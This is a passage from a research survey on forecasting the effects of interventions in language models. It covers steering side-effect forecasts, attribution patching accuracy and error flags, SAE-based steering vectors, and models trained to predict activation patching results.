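The matrix and the probes needed at most about 2,000 unsteered texts per model, compared with about 128,000 steered texts for measuring every effect directly. When the researchers left out one steered behaviour at a time and forecast its effects on the others, the rank correlations were 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. For the tenth of side effects with the largest forecasts, the predicted sign was right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

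Ong and colleagues describe side effects as "largely predictable", which seems generous. Two halves of their measurements agreed at 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts miss most of what could be predicted. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering worked better than the forecasts for finding the largest side effects. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar behaviour already steered also did better, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.52.

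Most of the error came from the probes, which are trained to detect a behaviour and may not register what causes it. When the researchers ran the interventions and applied the probes to the real change in activations, the correlations barely improved. The matrix $W$ was another possible source of error, because it comes from unaltered runs. In the two-unit network, the same kind of regression would give A and B equal weights of about 1.5, and so forecast the same effect for both, although the true weights are 3 and 0.

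These forecasts do extend to behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because forecasting a behaviour requires only a probe for it. However, the main results leave out between 21 and 30 of the 67 behaviours because the probes couldn't detect them reliably.

### Gradients as forecasts

A gradient can forecast the effect of intervening on any feature without a record of past interventions. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change in activation, and it works for ablation and steering as well as interchange interventions. The forecast applies only to the prompts used, but according to *AtP*, computing one for a new pair of prompts takes only two forward passes and one backward pass.

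The estimates vary widely in how well they match the effects of real interventions. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with real patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$, so estimates that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another of the same general kind.

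Zhang and Wang developed a warning sign that needs no patching. It compares the second-order term that the estimate leaves out with the estimate itself:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Suppose the output is $h^2$ and an intervention raises $h$ from 1 to 2. The output rises by 3, but the gradient at 1 gives an estimate of 2. The missing second-order term is 1, so $\tilde R$ is 0.5, and adding the term gives the correct rise of 3.

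In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with $\tilde R$ above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct. The flags are still useful for deciding where to use more computation. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. One attention head that helps detect the repeated name ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its $\tilde R$ was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

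The errors may also be predictable. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error on the calibration prompts was a good predictor of its error on the test prompts. A few real interventions can therefore improve the forecasts for many others.

Attribution graphs apply similar estimates to whole chains of features. In the version that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, each link gives a feature's contribution to a later feature or to the output on one prompt. The calculation holds attention patterns fixed, but a real intervention can change them, so researchers check the graph by suppressing or replacing its features and seeing whether later features and the output change as predicted. In one example, a model had to name the capital of the state containing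 Dallas, and the graph linked Dallas to Austin through features for Texas. When researchers replaced those with features for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

That check is demanding because only one answer counts as correct, but success on a chosen group of features doesn't show how many of the graph's other links are right. Zhang and Wang add that an SAE's encoder is non-linear, which introduces another source of error. They did not measure the size of this error.

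### Learning from past steering results

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, trained a model on the measured effects of steering. They generated short texts with Gemma-2 2B while steering it at layer 12, then ran those texts through the unsteered model and recorded how much more active each of 16,384 SAE latents was, on average, than on texts generated without steering. This measures how steering changes the content of the generated text, which is closer to what a user of steering wants to know than a change in later activations.

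One latent was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which nobody would have expected from the label "months". The latent turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

To forecast such effects, the researchers collected results for 50,000 steering vectors, all decoder directions from a larger SAE at the same layer. They fitted a linear function

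$$\hat y = xM + b$$

where $x$ is the steering vector and $\hat y$ is the forecast change in each latent. Column $M_j$ is then the direction with the largest forecast effect on latent $j$. To steer towards that latent, they took $M_j$ and subtracted a correction based on $b$, the part of the effect common to all steering vectors. For each training vector they had chosen a strength that increased the model's prediction loss by 0.5, so these were much stronger interventions than Duan's.

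Chalnev and colleagues tested the forecasts by steering with the vectors built from them. For each of nine topics, a language model rated the steered text for how well it matched the topic and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. With each method at its best strength, the new vectors averaged 0.37, compared with 0.13 for decoder directions and 0.12 for mean differences. The biggest difference was on London, where the new vector scored 0.58 and the others about 0.01. Some of the gain may come from the correction, which on its own raised the coherence ratings from 0.64 to 0.72.

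Good steering vectors don't prove that the whole forecast is accurate. The researchers also solved the equation for the vector that raises one latent and changes the others as little as possible. An accurate forecast would have made this work, but the average score was only 0.11. The function seems to identify directions with a large effect on the chosen latent, but it isn't reliable enough for calculating how to cancel all the side effects.

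The results were similar with a different opening phrase and in the larger Gemma-2 9B, where the researchers measured new effects and fitted the function again. The forecasts cover only latents in the SAE used for measurement. For concepts outside that SAE, the researchers learned a rotation that turns any decoder direction from the same layer into a steering vector. The rotation averaged 0.31 and beat the original method on five of the nine topics. But the researchers tested it on the same nine topics, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on the rare concepts it was meant for.

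### Language models that forecast interventions in words

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned language models to answer three kinds of question about a target model: what activates a feature, what happens if an internal activation is replaced, and what happens if part of the prompt is removed. Only an answer to the second kind is a forecast of an internal intervention.

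The training data came from real interchange interventions on simple factual prompts. For example, the prompt is "Paris is the capital of", followed by a list of possible answers, and one token's activations in a block of layers are replaced with those from a prompt about Rome. The explainer receives the prompt, the location of the change, and the new activation, which is inserted into its input as if it were a word. It has to predict whether the answer will change and what the answer will be. The table gives the percentage of new examples on which both parts were right.

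| Explainer | Forecasting Qwen3-8B | Forecasting Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, fine-tuned | 64.0 | 48.6 |
| The same model, fine-tuned without the activation | 59.9 | 45.2 |
| The other model, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 41.7 |
| The same model, not fine-tuned | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Each model forecast itself better than the other model forecast it. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself. But most of the accuracy didn't depend on the new activation. A copy of the target without the activation forecast better than the other model did with it. The copy has an advantage in working out the target's ordinary answer, which is the right forecast whenever the intervention doesn't change the answer.

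Llama's answer stayed the same in about 49% of the test cases. Running Llama once on each prompt and always forecasting no change would therefore have scored about 49%, as high as the fine-tuned explainer. But the explainer was better at predicting whether the answer would change. Its F1 score on that question, averaged over the two outcomes, was 77.5%, compared with about 33% for always forecasting no change.

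Models' advantage in forecasting their own behavior was larger for changes to the prompt. Li and colleagues added a hint to multiple-choice questions and asked models how the answer would change without it. Qwen forecast its own answer correctly 83.4% of the time, while Llama forecast Qwen's answer correctly 58.1% of the time. When models described what activates a feature, having similar activations mattered more than being the same model. Llama-3 8B, a closely related model, described Llama-3.1 8B's features as well as Llama-3.1 8B did, while the much larger Llama-3.1 70B did slightly worse.

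The patching forecasts covered new examples from the same dataset, with the same format and kind of intervention. An explainer that predicts those results well might still fail to predict the effect of amplifying an SAE latent during an open-ended conversation. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against real interventions when the stakes are high.

### Networks that learn from interventions on themselves

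Tomaszewski (2026) applied the rule about fixing forecasts most strictly in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, running the test interventions only after the forecasting model was final. In the main experiments, the network is a fixed circuit with 24 parts, and a second model learns to forecast what happens when some of them are removed, so "Themselves" in the title is a little misleading.

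The second model used the results of removing each part alone and of removing some pairs to forecast the results for other pairs. As the number of pairs it was given rose from 4 to 56, its average error fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the rank correlation with the real effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. In a control, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs. The error was then 0.074, compared with 0.014 without shuffling, so the model had learned more than the typical size of an effect.

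Pairs matter because single removals miss interactions. Let $c$ be the size of the change in the output, and

$$J_{ij} = c(i, j) - c(i) - c(j)$$

This is 1 for two redundant units with output $\max(A, B)$ and −1 for two units that are both required, with output $A \times B$. The second model was good at identifying redundant pairs but not pairs in which both units are required.

The forecasts were useful for choosing which change to make to the circuit, but not significantly more useful than a simple record of past results. In earlier experiments on repairing image classifiers, forecasts worked better than testing repairs directly on small pictures of clothing, given the same number of trials. On CIFAR-10, the forecasts still gave some indication of which repairs would help, but they no longer did better than direct testing. The circuit also had only 276 pairs of parts, so 56 trials covered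 a fifth of them. A single SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so a model that forecasts their joint effects would have to learn from a tiny fraction of them.
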